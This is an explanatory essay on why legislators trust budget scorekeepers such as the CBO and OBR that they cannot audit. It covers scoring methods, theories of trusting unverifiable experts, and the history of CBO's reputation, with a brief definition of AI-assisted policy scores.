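# Why Legislators Trust Budget Scorekeepers They Cannot Audit, and What This Implies for AI Policy Scores

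## What budget scorekeepers do and why legislators cannot check them

A budget scorekeeper is an official body that estimates what proposed laws would do to a government's revenue, spending and borrowing. The United States Congress has had one, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), since the 1970s, and the United Kingdom has had the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) since 2010. Economists and budget analysts produce the estimates, and neither body gives an opinion on whether a policy is a good idea. The estimate for a single bill is called a score in the United States and a costing in the United Kingdom. Legislators in both countries quote these figures, argue over them and consider them when voting, although very few could redo the calculations.

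### How a score comes about

Every score is the difference between two projections of revenue and spending over the coming years. One, the baseline, assumes that current law stays as it is, and the other assumes that the bill passes. The baseline is a benchmark for measuring bills, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does not try to guess which laws Congress will change later. In an earlier edition of its guide for Congress, CBO wrote that its baseline projections "are not predictions of budgetary or economic outcomes".

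In an invented country, people earn $1,000 billion a year above some high threshold and pay 30 per cent tax on it. Ignoring growth and inflation, the tax would bring in $300 billion a year under current law, or $3,000 billion over ten years, which is the baseline. A bill would raise the rate to 33 per cent. If nobody changed their behaviour in response, the tax would bring in $330 billion a year, and the bill would gain $300 billion over the decade.

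Some people will react, though. They will put more into pensions, take part of their pay as untaxed benefits, or put off selling assets. Suppose the analysts conclude that taxable income falls by 2 per cent, to $980 billion. A 33 per cent tax on that yields $323.4 billion, which is $23.4 billion a year above the baseline. The score is $234 billion. With other assumptions about the reaction, the same bill gets a very different score:

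| Assumed fall in taxable income | Revenue per year | Ten-year score |
|---|---|---|
| None | $330.0 billion | $300 billion |
| 1 per cent | $326.7 billion | $267 billion |
| 2 per cent | $323.4 billion | $234 billion |
| 4 per cent | $316.8 billion | $168 billion |
| 6.2 per cent | $309.5 billion | $95 billion |

Economists express the reaction as an elasticity, the percentage change in the taxed amount for each 1 per cent change in the tax rate. Going from 30 to 33 per cent is a 10 per cent rise, so a 2 per cent fall in income means an elasticity of -0.2. The first and last rows of the table are plausible. The Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) describes two tax models that anyone can download, one from the Budget Lab at Yale and one from the Policy Simulation Library. For profits on the sale of assets, the default elasticity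 is -0.62 in the Yale model and zero in the other. With those defaults, the invented bill's score would be about $95 billion and $300 billion, respectively.

Tax estimators usually work from a large sample of tax returns rather than one big total, a method called microsimulation. Each return stands for many similar taxpayers. A program calculates the tax on every return under current law and under the bill, multiplies the difference by the number of taxpayers the return stands for, and adds up the results to get the change in revenue. Because the sample is always some years old, estimators also have to "age" it by adjusting incomes and population to match the years ahead.

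The baseline can affect a score as much as assumptions about behaviour do. Federal law limits how much state and local tax people can deduct from their income. The limit is about $40,000 for most filers through 2029 and drops to $10,000 in 2030. The Congressional Research Service used the Yale model to estimate the effect of a bill that would impose the $10,000 limit immediately. It found a gain of $155 billion over ten years, with none from 2031 on because existing law already imposes the lower limit by then. Against a baseline that kept the higher limit, the estimated gain from the same bill would be far larger.

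A "conventional" score assumes that a policy leaves gross national product unchanged, though estimators may let people shift income between years, sectors or types of pay, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Overview of Revenue Estimating Responsibilities*. For example, if Congress began to tax employer-provided health insurance as wages, employers would owe more in Social Security contributions. Because total pay cannot change under the convention, the estimators assume that take-home wages fall. Critics sometimes call such estimates "static", which is misleading because they include taxpayers' reactions.

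Dynamic scoring drops the fixed-economy rule. Suppose the invented government collects $5,000 billion a year in taxes, and the analysts judge that the higher rate would leave the economy 0.04 per cent smaller. Revenue falls by $2 billion a year, or $20 billion over the decade, so the dynamic score is $214 billion instead of $234 billion. Unless Congress directs otherwise, CBO leaves such effects out of the estimates that Congress uses to enforce its budget. Most bills are too small to move the economy, and the feedback CBO has estimated for large policy changes has generally been small compared with the direct effects. A dynamic score also requires more judgements, about how much people would work, save and invest.

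### Who estimates what

Congress gets its budget estimates from two bodies, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT). JCT is a committee of members from both chambers, and its nonpartisan staff make the estimates. The law requires CBO to use JCT's estimates for tax legislation, and JCT measures them against CBO's revenue baseline. According to the Congressional Budget Office (2026), JCT covers income, payroll, excise, estate and gift taxes, while CBO estimates spending and some other revenue, such as customs duties and fines. For the big 2022 budget bill, JCT estimated the clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the clean energy grants. So when newspapers report "the CBO score" of a tax cut, JCT usually produced most of the number.

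Much of this work never becomes public. Any member of Congress can ask JCT for an estimate, and JCT gives the answer only to that member. It received 2,328 requests in 2022 and a record 8,612 in 2013, though not all were for estimates. CBO also gives committees confidential preliminary figures while they draft bills, and the drafters sometimes change a proposal in response before other members see it.

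Whereas CBO gives Congress an alternative to the executive's figures, the OBR makes the forecast that the British government adopts as its own. Twice a year it forecasts the economy and the public finances five years ahead. Government departments, mainly the tax authority and the welfare department, usually draft the costings of new taxes and benefits. OBR staff then question the drafts, ask for changes and certify the result. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that, for the Budget of October 2026, the OBR asked for more information about many of the draft costings, or for changes to them. It also reports that the government altered one measure slightly after the certification deadline, so the OBR could not certify that costing and used the government's own figure until the next forecast.

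Another difference matters a good deal to opposition parties. A member of Congress from the minority party can ask CBO what a draft bill would cost, and will get an answer if the analysts have time. A British opposition party cannot ask the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to cost its rival plan, because the law bars the OBR from considering the effect of alternative policies (OBR, *Annual report and accounts 2025-26*, 2026).

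### What force the numbers have

A CBO score does not formally bind anyone. CBO calls its estimates advisory, and the House and Senate Budget Committees decide whether to use them to enforce budget rules. (CBO uses "scorekeepers" only for those committees, but the word commonly refers to the estimators.) Members enforce the rules by raising points of order, which are objections that a bill breaks a rule. If the objection is upheld, the chamber cannot proceed with the offending text unless it votes to waive the rule. If no member objects, the rule has no effect.

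The estimates matter most in reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. In return, the bill has to meet dollar targets that Congress set beforehand in a budget resolution. Senators can also strike out provisions that have no budgetary effect, or that add to deficits after the years the budget covers (usually ten), unless 60 of them vote to waive the rule. All of these tests depend on budget estimates, and because the last one concerns later deficits, CBO adds information about later decades to its estimates.

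A bad score does not by itself stop a bill. Congress passed the 2025 tax and spending law through reconciliation, and CBO supplied estimates along the way. The law was projected to add $3.4 trillion to the national debt over a decade (Mascaro, 2026, *Trump's 'Big Beautiful Bill' projected to add a big, unbeautiful $3.4 trillion*). The majority sets its own dollar targets in a budget resolution and can set them to allow for a large deficit.

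The OBR's figures constrain the government in a different way. British governments set fiscal rules for themselves, and once a year the OBR judges whether the government is on course to meet them. The main rule now requires the current budget, which leaves out investment, to be in surplus in 2029-30. In October 2026 the OBR found that the government would meet this rule with £15 billion to spare, and a second target, for debt-like liabilities to fall as a share of the economy, with £24 billion to spare. If the OBR had instead forecast a current budget deficit for 2029-30, the finance minister would have had to raise taxes, cut spending, or admit to breaking the rule.

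A margin of £15 billion is thin. By the end of the forecast period the government will be raising and spending more than £1.5 trillion a year, so the margin is about 1 per cent of either. The OBR estimated that a one-point change in interest rates would change debt costs by £16 billion, more than the whole margin. The OBR's own summary, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (Hall-Strutt, 2026), called the margin "small relative to risks around the forecast". Because the government either meets the rule or breaks it, a modest revision to an uncertain forecast can decide whether it has kept its word.

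The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published 779 cost estimates in 2025, about three for every working day, along with 102 reports and other products, according to *CBO’s Recent Publications and Work in Progress as of December 31, 2025* (2026). Another 270 estimates were in preparation at the end of the year. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations*, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, asked for $76.3 million for fiscal 2027, 85 per cent of it for pay and benefits. CBO had 274 staff in March 2026 and expected to shrink to about 268 because of the cost of better cybersecurity; the requested budget would raise that to 285. The OBR is much smaller, with 55 staff at the end of March 2026 and an annual budget of £6.372 million. It needs fewer staff partly because the departments do the first round of work.

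### What an audit would take

Auditing a score means running the same calculations on the same data with the same assumptions to check that the result matches, then changing the assumptions one at a time to see how much the result changes. Legislators judge the people who make the estimates all the time, but that is separate from auditing the score. An audit requires code, data, an account of the judgements, time and skill.

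Some of the scorekeepers' code is public. CBO's website links to 24 code repositories, and CBO may publish descriptions of models whose code it does not post. But the Congressional Research Service, which itself works for Congress, now runs the two open models rather than JCT's when it wants a quick tax estimate.

The data are a harder problem. JCT works from confidential tax returns. The open models start from a public file of 2015 returns, which their makers have adjusted to represent later years, estimating any missing information. This seems to do little harm for simple changes. When the Congressional Research Service ran both models on a rise in the top income tax rate to 39.6 per cent, they estimated ten-year gains of $459 billion and $465 billion. For a larger deduction for owners of certain businesses, they estimated costs of $199 billion and $67 billion. That deduction depends on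 business details that the 2015 file does not contain, so each set of modellers had to estimate them. The models also disagreed about a cut in the top rate on asset sales and dividends, with estimates of $220 billion and $122 billion. Their different elasticities do not explain this gap, since giving both models the same one would have widened it. The Congressional Research Service attributed the gap to the underlying data.

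Agreement between the two models also doesn't prove much, because they share a source. Both models' estimates of the 2026 cost of the existing lower rates on asset sales and dividends are about 15 per cent above JCT's.

Even CBO cannot get all the data it wants. For years the Department of Education gave it data on the incomes of people with student loans and grants. In 2024 the department began getting some income data on borrowers directly from the tax authority. That made the data protected tax information, which CBO has no legal right to see. Swagel told Congress that this would significantly weaken CBO's analysis of student aid and asked for a change in the law.

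CBO's estimates also depend on its analysts' judgement. CBO has to describe the basis of each estimate, and its analysts answer members' questions, so a reader can often learn what they considered. It is harder to learn why they chose 2 per cent rather than 4, because such choices come from reading research, talking to outside experts and weighing conflicting evidence. The Congressional Budget Office's *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation* (2025) lists several difficulties, including programmes whose eligible population varies and costs that depend on a future event. CBO aims for the middle of the likely range. It publishes a single figure because the budget process relies on specific dollar amounts, as Hall (2018), then its director, told the House Budget Committee in *Testimony on Seven Things to Know About CBO’s Analyses*. An auditor with all the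 code and tax returns could reproduce that figure exactly and still not know whether 2 per cent was right.

Legislators also have little time to check an estimate. CBO almost always finishes its estimate before the floor vote, but a member who receives it in time to vote may not have time to rebuild it. This kind of work can take months. In Britain, work on the October 2026 forecast ran from July to 22 October and included dozens of meetings in which the OBR challenged officials from other departments. The OBR published the forecast on 28 October, the day of the Budget. The work also takes skill. Most of CBO's staff are economists or policy analysts with advanced degrees, and many have spent years on one subject.

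Legislators have some of the code, a written account of the main judgements, and the chance to question the analysts. They lack the confidential records and the time, and nearly all of them lack the training. A party with money could hire economists to supply the training, but it could not buy the tax returns. Legislators "cannot audit" a score in the sense that they cannot rebuild it before they have to vote, though they can question it and compare it with other estimates.

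An AI policy score is an estimate of a policy's budgetary effect in which an AI system does a substantial part of the analysis. The system might choose the data, write the simulation, or settle on the 2 per cent figure. An ordinary tax model does not count, however elaborate, because people wrote its rules and picked its assumptions. CBO's budget request for 2027 includes money for AI platforms, but an estimate does not become an AI policy score because an analyst used one to tidy up a spreadsheet. The boundary is less clear when the system summarises the research and the analyst takes the elasticity from the summary.

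## Theory: when it is reasonable to trust an expert you cannot check

A legislator who cannot reproduce a score may still have good reasons to believe it. Those reasons must come from what she knows about the people who made it, such as what they want and what would happen to them if they lied. Economists have modeled this problem as an informed adviser talking to an uninformed decision maker, and philosophers have asked when a layperson is justified in trusting an expert.

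### Advice from someone with a stake

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an adviser who knows something the decision maker does not and who wants a somewhat different decision than she does. The adviser faces no direct penalty for lying, and the decision maker cannot check what she hears. They found that the adviser in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

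Suppose an agency knows how much money its programme will need next year, while legislators know only that the figure is between zero and $100 billion, with every amount equally likely. Legislators want to grant exactly what the programme needs, and the agency always wants $10 billion more than that. If legislators believed any figure the agency named, it would always add $10 billion, so they cannot take its figure at face value. The agency can still credibly tell them whether the need is above or below $30 billion. Legislators who hear "below" grant $15 billion, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above" grant $65 billion. An agency that needs exactly $30 billion would like $40 billion, and both grants miss that by $25 billion. If it needs less, it prefers the smaller grant, and if it needs more, it prefers the larger one, so it has no reason to lie. If it tried to send a more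 precise message, it would be tempted to exaggerate.

An agency that wanted only $5 billion extra could credibly report one of three ranges, with boundaries at about $13 billion and $47 billion. Legislators would learn nothing from an agency that wanted $25 billion extra. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under certain assumptions, advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

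Scorekeepers publish single figures, such as $234 billion. In this model, legislators can take such a figure at face value only if the scorekeeper wants the same decision as they do. When the two parties disagree about a tax bill, the scorekeeper cannot want the same decision as both. At best, the scorekeeper does not care what happens to the bill and wants only to get the number right, but legislators cannot observe that directly.

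In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins model a voter who faces two options. A speaker, who may lie, tells her that one of them is better or worse, and she is unsure what he wants and what he knows. According to Lupia's (2004) summary, a speaker without outside help persuades the voter only if she thinks he shares her interests and knows the answer. Three outside conditions can substitute for knowing these things about him: a chance that someone will verify the statement, a penalty for lying, and an effort that is visibly burdensome to the speaker.

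A penalty deters an expert from shading a score when its expected cost exceeds what she would gain. Suppose shading a score is worth $100,000 to a partisan analyst, and there is a one in five chance that someone finds out. If exposure would cost her $400,000 in lost earnings, the expected cost of shading is $80,000, so she does it. If she would lose $600,000, the expected cost is $120,000, and she stays honest. In the second case, a legislator who knew these figures could trust her without knowing anything about her politics.

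Someone who goes to great trouble to make a statement reveals that the outcome matters to him, but the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) produces estimates routinely, so its effort reveals less. Verification is also weak, because almost nobody can redo the estimates in time. Ederer and Min (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, found that a small chance of catching lies may not help the listener. In their model, the speaker lies more as the chance of detection rises, and while that chance is small, the extra lying leaves both sides exactly as well off as before. Occasional checks on a scorekeeper may therefore achieve little unless they carry a penalty.

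Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for persuasion concern what the listener perceives. A voter who wrongly thinks a speaker shares her interests will believe him and be deceived, so widespread trust in a scorekeeper does not show that the scorekeeper deserves it.

### What a finding against interest is worth

*The value of biased information* (Calvert 1985) showed that a rational decision maker may do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) explained that this is because a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation warns the decision maker of harm in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

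Suppose a minister is 90 per cent sure that a project is worth building, and will build it unless his confidence falls below 50 per cent. A neutral adviser is right four times out of five. If she advises against the project, the minister's confidence drops to 69 per cent and he builds it anyway, so her advice never changes his decision. Another adviser is biased towards such projects, and recommends all of the good ones and 70 per cent of the bad ones. When this adviser opposes a project, it is certainly bad, and the minister drops it. That happens only 3 per cent of the time, but it makes the biased adviser more useful to this minister than the neutral one. *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compared advisers who lean towards the decision maker's initial view with advisers who lean against it, and found that each kind is better in some circumstances.

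Unlike the minister, who knows which way his adviser leans, legislators often don't know whether a scorekeeper leans at all. They can learn something about this from a finding against interest, which is an estimate that hurts the party that appointed the scorekeeper or controls its budget.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose a legislator thinks a scorekeeper is equally likely to be neutral or to favour the party that appointed its head. She expects a neutral scorekeeper to issue a finding against interest half the time, and a partisan one a tenth of the time. Out of 100 such scorekeepers, 25 of the 50 neutral ones and 5 of the 50 partisan ones would issue the finding. So if the scorekeeper issues it, her belief that it is neutral rises from 50 per cent to 25 in 30, or 83 per cent.

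Odds make it easier to combine several findings. A neutral scorekeeper is five times as likely as a biased one to produce a finding against interest (0.5 divided by 0.1), so each such finding multiplies the odds of neutrality by five. Each favourable finding multiplies them by five ninths (0.5 divided by 0.9).

| Findings so far | Odds, neutral to partisan | Belief that it is neutral |
|---|---|---|
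| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One favourable | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| One against interest | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| One of each | 25 to 9 | 74% |
| Two against interest | 25 to 1 | 96% |

Favourable findings count against the scorekeeper's neutrality, but less heavily than findings against interest count for it. Three favourable findings are enough to cancel one against interest. If ten findings split evenly, the legislator would be 99 per cent sure that the scorekeeper was neutral. If nine of the ten were favourable, she would be less than 3 per cent sure.

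These figures depend on her guesses about how the two kinds of scorekeeper behave. If a partisan one would issue findings against interest 40 per cent of the time instead of 10, one such finding would raise her belief only to 56 per cent, and she would need fourteen in a row to reach 96 per cent.

The step from 83 to 96 per cent also assumes that the second finding is new evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used Bayes' rule to make a similar point about two experts. The second expert's agreement adds nothing if he would be just as likely to agree when the first was wrong. Suppose a scorekeeper finds a tax cut expensive, and a month later scores a slightly amended version. A sudden reversal would look odd, so even a partisan scorekeeper would produce much the same figure again, and the legislator should stay at 83 per cent.

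A partisan scorekeeper could exploit the legislator's method by scoring small bills honestly and saving its bias for large ones. On small bills it would then issue findings against interest half the time, just as a neutral scorekeeper would. Each such finding multiplies the odds by one, so her belief that the scorekeeper is neutral should stay at 50 per cent however many she sees. If she gives them the same weight as findings on large bills, two will raise her belief to 96 per cent, and she will then trust a biased score of a large bill. A partisan could even issue findings against interest more often than a neutral scorekeeper would. If it did so on 60 per cent of small bills, the first such finding should lower her belief to 45 per cent.

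Economists have long studied this strategy. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled people who build a reputation through reliable behaviour, and described when they benefit from exploiting it. In an experiment by Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), *Fool Me Once*, leaders had private information about an investment that often benefited them more than their followers. To stay credible, the leaders sometimes gave up potentially profitable chances to recommend investing. One natural defence is to start with low stakes and raise them over time, as happens in the model of Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), *Starting small to communicate*, when the potential conflict of interest is large. But a patient partisan would also build a clean record on small matters.

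A legislator should therefore give most weight to findings that hurt the governing party's chances of getting something it badly wanted. CBO has issued a few, against the plans of presidents whose party had chosen its director. Such cases are rare, so she should revise her trust in the scorekeeper slowly. Even a bad score for a very large bill may do the majority little harm if it has the votes to pass the bill anyway.

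Concern for reputation can distort honest advice as well. Morris's *Political correctness* (2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but fears looking biased. She may avoid the answer that a biased adviser would give, even when she thinks it is correct, so that people will listen to her next time. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys nothing. A neutral scorekeeper might likewise shade its estimates against the party that appointed its head. If that raised its rate of findings against interest from 50 to 60 per cent, each such finding would multiply the odds that it was neutral by six instead of five, even though its scores had become less accurate.

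### Goldman's tests for a novice

A neutral scorekeeper can also be incompetent, so legislators need some evidence of skill. Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, while remaining a novice. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- credentials, and ratings by people qualified to judge experts
- signs of interest or bias
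- track records.

A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection and another does not. Goldman accepted this as an indirect sign of expertise, though he warned that quick, smooth replies may only show that someone is a practised debater. Legislators can look for this sign when a scorekeeper's director testifies before a committee.

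Agreement among experts is evidence that they are right only to the extent that they reached their views independently. If a guru's devoted followers all agree with him, their agreement gives no further reason to believe him. The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, when the two open tax models agree, because both start from the same public file of tax returns.

Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs to show how interests matter. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The ratio between these rates is 7.6, not far from the invented ratio of five in the Bayes example. If a reader thought the two kinds of sponsor equally likely beforehand, an unfavourable conclusion should make them 88 per cent sure that a nonprofit sponsored the study. Companies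 may have chosen more promising drugs to study, which would explain some of the gap without any bias.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. For example, few people can predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check the prediction. A novice who has seen someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person has expertise, without learning any astronomy. Experts with a proven record can then vouch for others or train them.

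Budget forecasts can be checked, like the prediction of an eclipse, because the deficit for a given year eventually becomes public. A score is harder to test because it estimates the effect of a bill. Goldman's novice can see that a treated machine recovers faster than untreated ones, but no one can observe the same country without the bill.

Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic about whether a novice who tries to assess rival experts will reliably reach a better justified judgement. That is a serious worry for a juror, who hears two strangers once and cannot look up their records. Legislators are better placed, because they deal with the same scorekeeper for years and can ask former colleagues how it treated them.

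### Rules in place of judgement

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials tie themselves to strict quantitative rules when they are politically weak. Officials who face powerful and suspicious outsiders adopt such rules because a decision that follows from a rule looks less like a personal choice, while those whose judgement others accept have little reason to reduce it to a formula. Porter contrasted French state engineers, who calculated a great deal but belonged to a secure elite and kept plenty of room for discretion, with the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps planned dams and waterways while rival agencies, railways and power companies attacked its figures, and over several decades its cost-benefit analysis became more uniform and more bound by rules.

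A strict rule makes analysts' work easier to check, because an outsider can tell whether they followed the rule without knowing whether their answer is right. It also makes their motives matter less. If a rule fully determined the score, a neutral scorekeeper and a partisan one would publish the same number, so a reader could not use a finding against interest to tell them apart.

Some accuracy may be lost in exchange. The fixed-economy rule in conventional scoring is wrong for some large bills, but it removes a judgement the parties would fight over. This fits Porter's account well, and it also suggests that a long rulebook may be a sign of how little others trust an institution. Rules also cover only part of the work. In the invented tax example, no rule required the analysts to assume that taxable income would fall by 2 per cent.

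### What the models of fiscal councils add

Economists who write about fiscal councils, the public bodies that forecast or assess a government's finances, have mostly asked what good these councils could do. In *What Should Fiscal Councils Do?*, Calmfors and Wren-Lewis (2011) considered six explanations for "deficit bias", the tendency of governments to borrow more than is good for society, and asked what a council could do about each.

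| Why governments borrow too much | What a council could do |
|---|---|
| Voters or ministers misjudge the public finances | Publish unbiased forecasts and information |
| Voters or ministers are impatient | Remind them of the long-term costs |
| A party expects its rivals to inherit the debt | Make it more embarrassing to break a fiscal rule |
| Each interest group ignores the cost of its demands to everyone else | Give ministers and coalition partners a common basis for bargaining |
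| Governments are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain | Defend the rules, and point out when a stimulus is justified |
| Today's voters knowingly leave the bill to later generations | Very little, unless it can take decisions itself |

Even so, Calmfors and Wren-Lewis concluded that councils should only advise, because people disagree about the right level of public debt, and choices about taxes and the size of the state belong to elected governments. They thought a council would work best alongside a fiscal rule that politicians had set, because the rule would give it a democratically chosen standard for judging policy.

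Calmfors and Wren-Lewis also worried about whether fiscal councils would survive. An opposition party may propose a council as part of its attack on the government, then find it inconvenient after taking office. A reputation for impartial and competent work makes interference politically damaging, but building one takes time. Until then, a council needs formal protection, such as long non-renewable terms, limits on dismissal and a budget fixed for years ahead. They also recommended regular outside evaluations, because a council that answers to nobody is easier to attack. They saw a risk in forecasting too, because forecasts are usually wrong, sometimes badly, and a council that makes them could lose credibility it needs for its other tasks.

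*The political economy of fiscal transparency and independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof, 2017) models how better information affects government borrowing. In the model, voters see the public services they receive but not how much the government borrowed to provide them. Services in the first period equal the government's competence plus luck plus borrowing. The debt reduces services in the second period, and an election takes place between the two. Suppose a government of average competence could provide services worth 100 and borrows another 5 to look better. Voters expect this, subtract 5 from the 105 they see, and correctly conclude that the government is average. If it had not borrowed, they would still have subtracted 5 and concluded that it could provide only 95, so it borrows even though this does not make it look better than average.

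In the model, a council gives voters more precise information, and the effect on borrowing depends on what the information is about. When voters care only about competence, better information about competence reduces borrowing, because they then rely less on services to judge the government. Better information about the state of the economy increases borrowing. It lets voters separate luck from competence, so they treat good services as stronger evidence of competence, and the government has more reason to inflate them. This is awkward for councils, because they usually produce or check economic forecasts. Information about the debt itself has no effect, since voters have already worked out how much the government will borrow.

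Voters may also support a party for reasons unrelated to competence, such as ideology. A government with a large advantage of this kind has something to lose if voters learn how competent it is. Beetsma and colleagues simulated 20,000 cases. In roughly 94 per cent of them, voters wanted the more precise information about competence however large the government's advantage was. The government wanted it regardless of its advantage in only about 20 per cent, and in the rest it opposed the information once its advantage was large enough. On this account, a council is most at risk from a government that voters like for reasons other than its competence.

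The model assumes the council is honest, so it cannot explain why anyone would believe the council. The other theories offer several explanations but cannot determine which one applies to a real scorekeeper. Analysts may publish the same score whether they fear exposure, follow a strict rule or want to be right. Legislators may believe the score for any of those reasons, or use it without believing it because they need some number to bargain over. Telling the explanations apart requires cases in which one condition fails and the others hold. For example, if fear of exposure kept the analysts honest, their scores should become biased once nobody could expose them, but if their own standards kept them honest, the scores should not change.

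## How the Congressional Budget Office built its reputation

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has had ten directors in half a century and has worked for Congresses run by each party. Several times, an honest estimate was bound to hurt the people who had hired the estimators. CBO's conduct in those cases is the best evidence about why legislators came to trust it.

### An office with little legal protection

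Before 1974 only the president produced a complete set of federal budget figures, and members of Congress who doubted them had no comparable figures to check them against. Conflict over the budget grew worse under Richard Nixon, who would sign a spending bill and then refuse to spend the money on programmes he opposed, a practice called impoundment. Congress responded with the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act, which restricted impoundment, gave each chamber a budget committee and created CBO. Nixon signed it in July 1974.

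Philip Joyce, a professor of public policy, has written the fullest history of the office, in *The Congressional Budget Office* (2011) and *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* (2024). He interviewed many of the participants, worked at CBO for five years, and plainly admires it, so his account is well informed and friendly.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 601. Establishment*, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate (by custom a senior member of the majority) appoint the director after hearing from the two budget committees. They must choose "without regard to political affiliation", and the director must hire staff by the same standard. The director serves a four-year term and can be reappointed without limit. Either chamber can remove the director by resolution, without giving a reason.

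In practice, the two budget committees take turns recommending a candidate for director, and congressional leaders have accepted the choice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* (2019), which relied on press reports. Nothing forces the leaders to act quickly, and CBO had acting directors for almost two years after the second director left in April 1987.

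These arrangements give CBO little of the formal protection that Calmfors and Wren-Lewis recommended for a young fiscal council. CBO must also ask Congress for funding every year. One version of the 1974 bill would have given the director a six-year term, according to Budget Counsel's *CBA, as Enacted (Contents)*, but it too let either chamber remove him. CBO has had so little formal protection from Congress that such protection cannot explain its independence.

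The law does keep the president out of the choice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, lacks that protection. GAO had repeatedly ruled that the Trump administration was breaking the impoundment rules of the 1974 Act. In November 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to lead GAO for 15 years (Rosenberg 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). Members of Congress had 24 hours to find candidates, whereas a congressional commission had spent more than a year on the previous search. Leading Democrats called the process a "sham" (Heckman 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*).

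### Rivlin's choices

Robert Reischauer, who helped set up the Congressional Budget Office and later ran it, said the House wanted something like a manhole, where someone would lift the cover, drop in a bill and twenty minutes later get back a piece of paper with the cost. The Senate wanted an office that would also study policy in depth. The Senate's candidate, the economist Alice Rivlin, became the first director in February 1975. She had served in Democratic administrations and came from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation that many members thought was left of centre.

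The Act said little about how CBO should work, so Rivlin and a few colleagues made many of those decisions at a meeting in March 1975. They separated the analysts who would estimate the cost of bills from those who would write longer studies. Rivlin hired for technical skill, and she thought the readability of reports mattered perhaps as much as their analysis. She also decided that CBO would never recommend a policy, which she later called her most important decision, according to LegBranch's *If you don’t like the score, play better*.

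Crawford and Sobel's model of advice suggests why CBO's rule against making recommendations was useful. An adviser who recommends a policy reveals that she cares what happens to it, and in the model a listener who wants something else should then discount her figures. The rule also lets opponents and supporters of a bill quote the same estimate, because neither has to explain away CBO's opinion of the bill. It keeps the analysts' private preferences out of the reports but does not remove them.

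Rivlin was less careful about publicity. She held press conferences and appeared on network news, and members of Congress rebuked her for it. She became less visible later in her tenure, and most of her successors have stayed out of the public eye, according to *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress* (Joyce, 2021).

### The contested estimates

Seven episodes did much to build CBO's reputation or cast doubt on it. The last column of the table marks the findings against interest.

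| Year | Subject | Who appointed the director | Who controlled Congress | Against interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Carter's energy plan | Democrats | Democrats | Yes |
| 1981 | Reagan's economic assumptions | Democrats | Democratic House, Republican Senate | Only for the Senate majority |
| 1994 | Clinton's health plan | Democrats | Democrats | Yes |
| 2001 | Surpluses before the Bush tax cut | Republicans | Republicans, narrowly | No |
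| 2010 | Affordable Care Act | Democrats | Democrats | Not in its final form |
| 2017 | Repeal of the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | Republicans | Yes |
| 2025 | Tax and spending act | Both parties | Republicans | Yes |

Many Republicans doubted that Rivlin could be nonpartisan. CBO's early questions about President Ford's budget assumptions did not reassure them, because a partisan Democrat would also have criticised a Republican president. In 1977, CBO criticised the assumptions behind President Carter's energy plan, his main domestic priority. According to Joyce, Republicans in Congress then began to change their minds about the office.

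Ronald Reagan took office promising to cut taxes, spend more on defence and balance the budget. CBO disputed the optimistic economic forecasts on which that promise depended. Joyce said at a 2015 event, transcribed in Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at 40*, that the administration had wanted to get rid of Rivlin but that Pete Domenici, the Republican who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, had refused. The Republican majority in the Senate could have removed her without the House's consent, so Domenici passed up a chance to silence a critic of his own party's president. Rivlin stayed until August 1983, almost eight months after her term had expired.

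Rivlin's successor, Rudolph Penner, had been chief economist at the White House budget office under Ford. He kept her staff and rules. This may have mattered as much to CBO's reputation as any single estimate, because replacing the staff would have led both parties to see CBO as something the majority controls.

The Clinton health plan would have created health alliances, through which most people would have bought insurance. CBO, by then under Reischauer, concluded that the alliances' transactions belonged in the federal budget, which helped opponents portray the plan as a vast expansion of government. It also estimated that the plan would add to the deficit, although the administration had promised to reduce it. Congress never passed the plan. Joyce says that people blame or credit CBO for helping to defeat it, but the plan had many other opponents. CBO's decision about the alliances was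 a matter of classification, so no later data could show whether it was right, and Democrats had to accept or reject it on trust.

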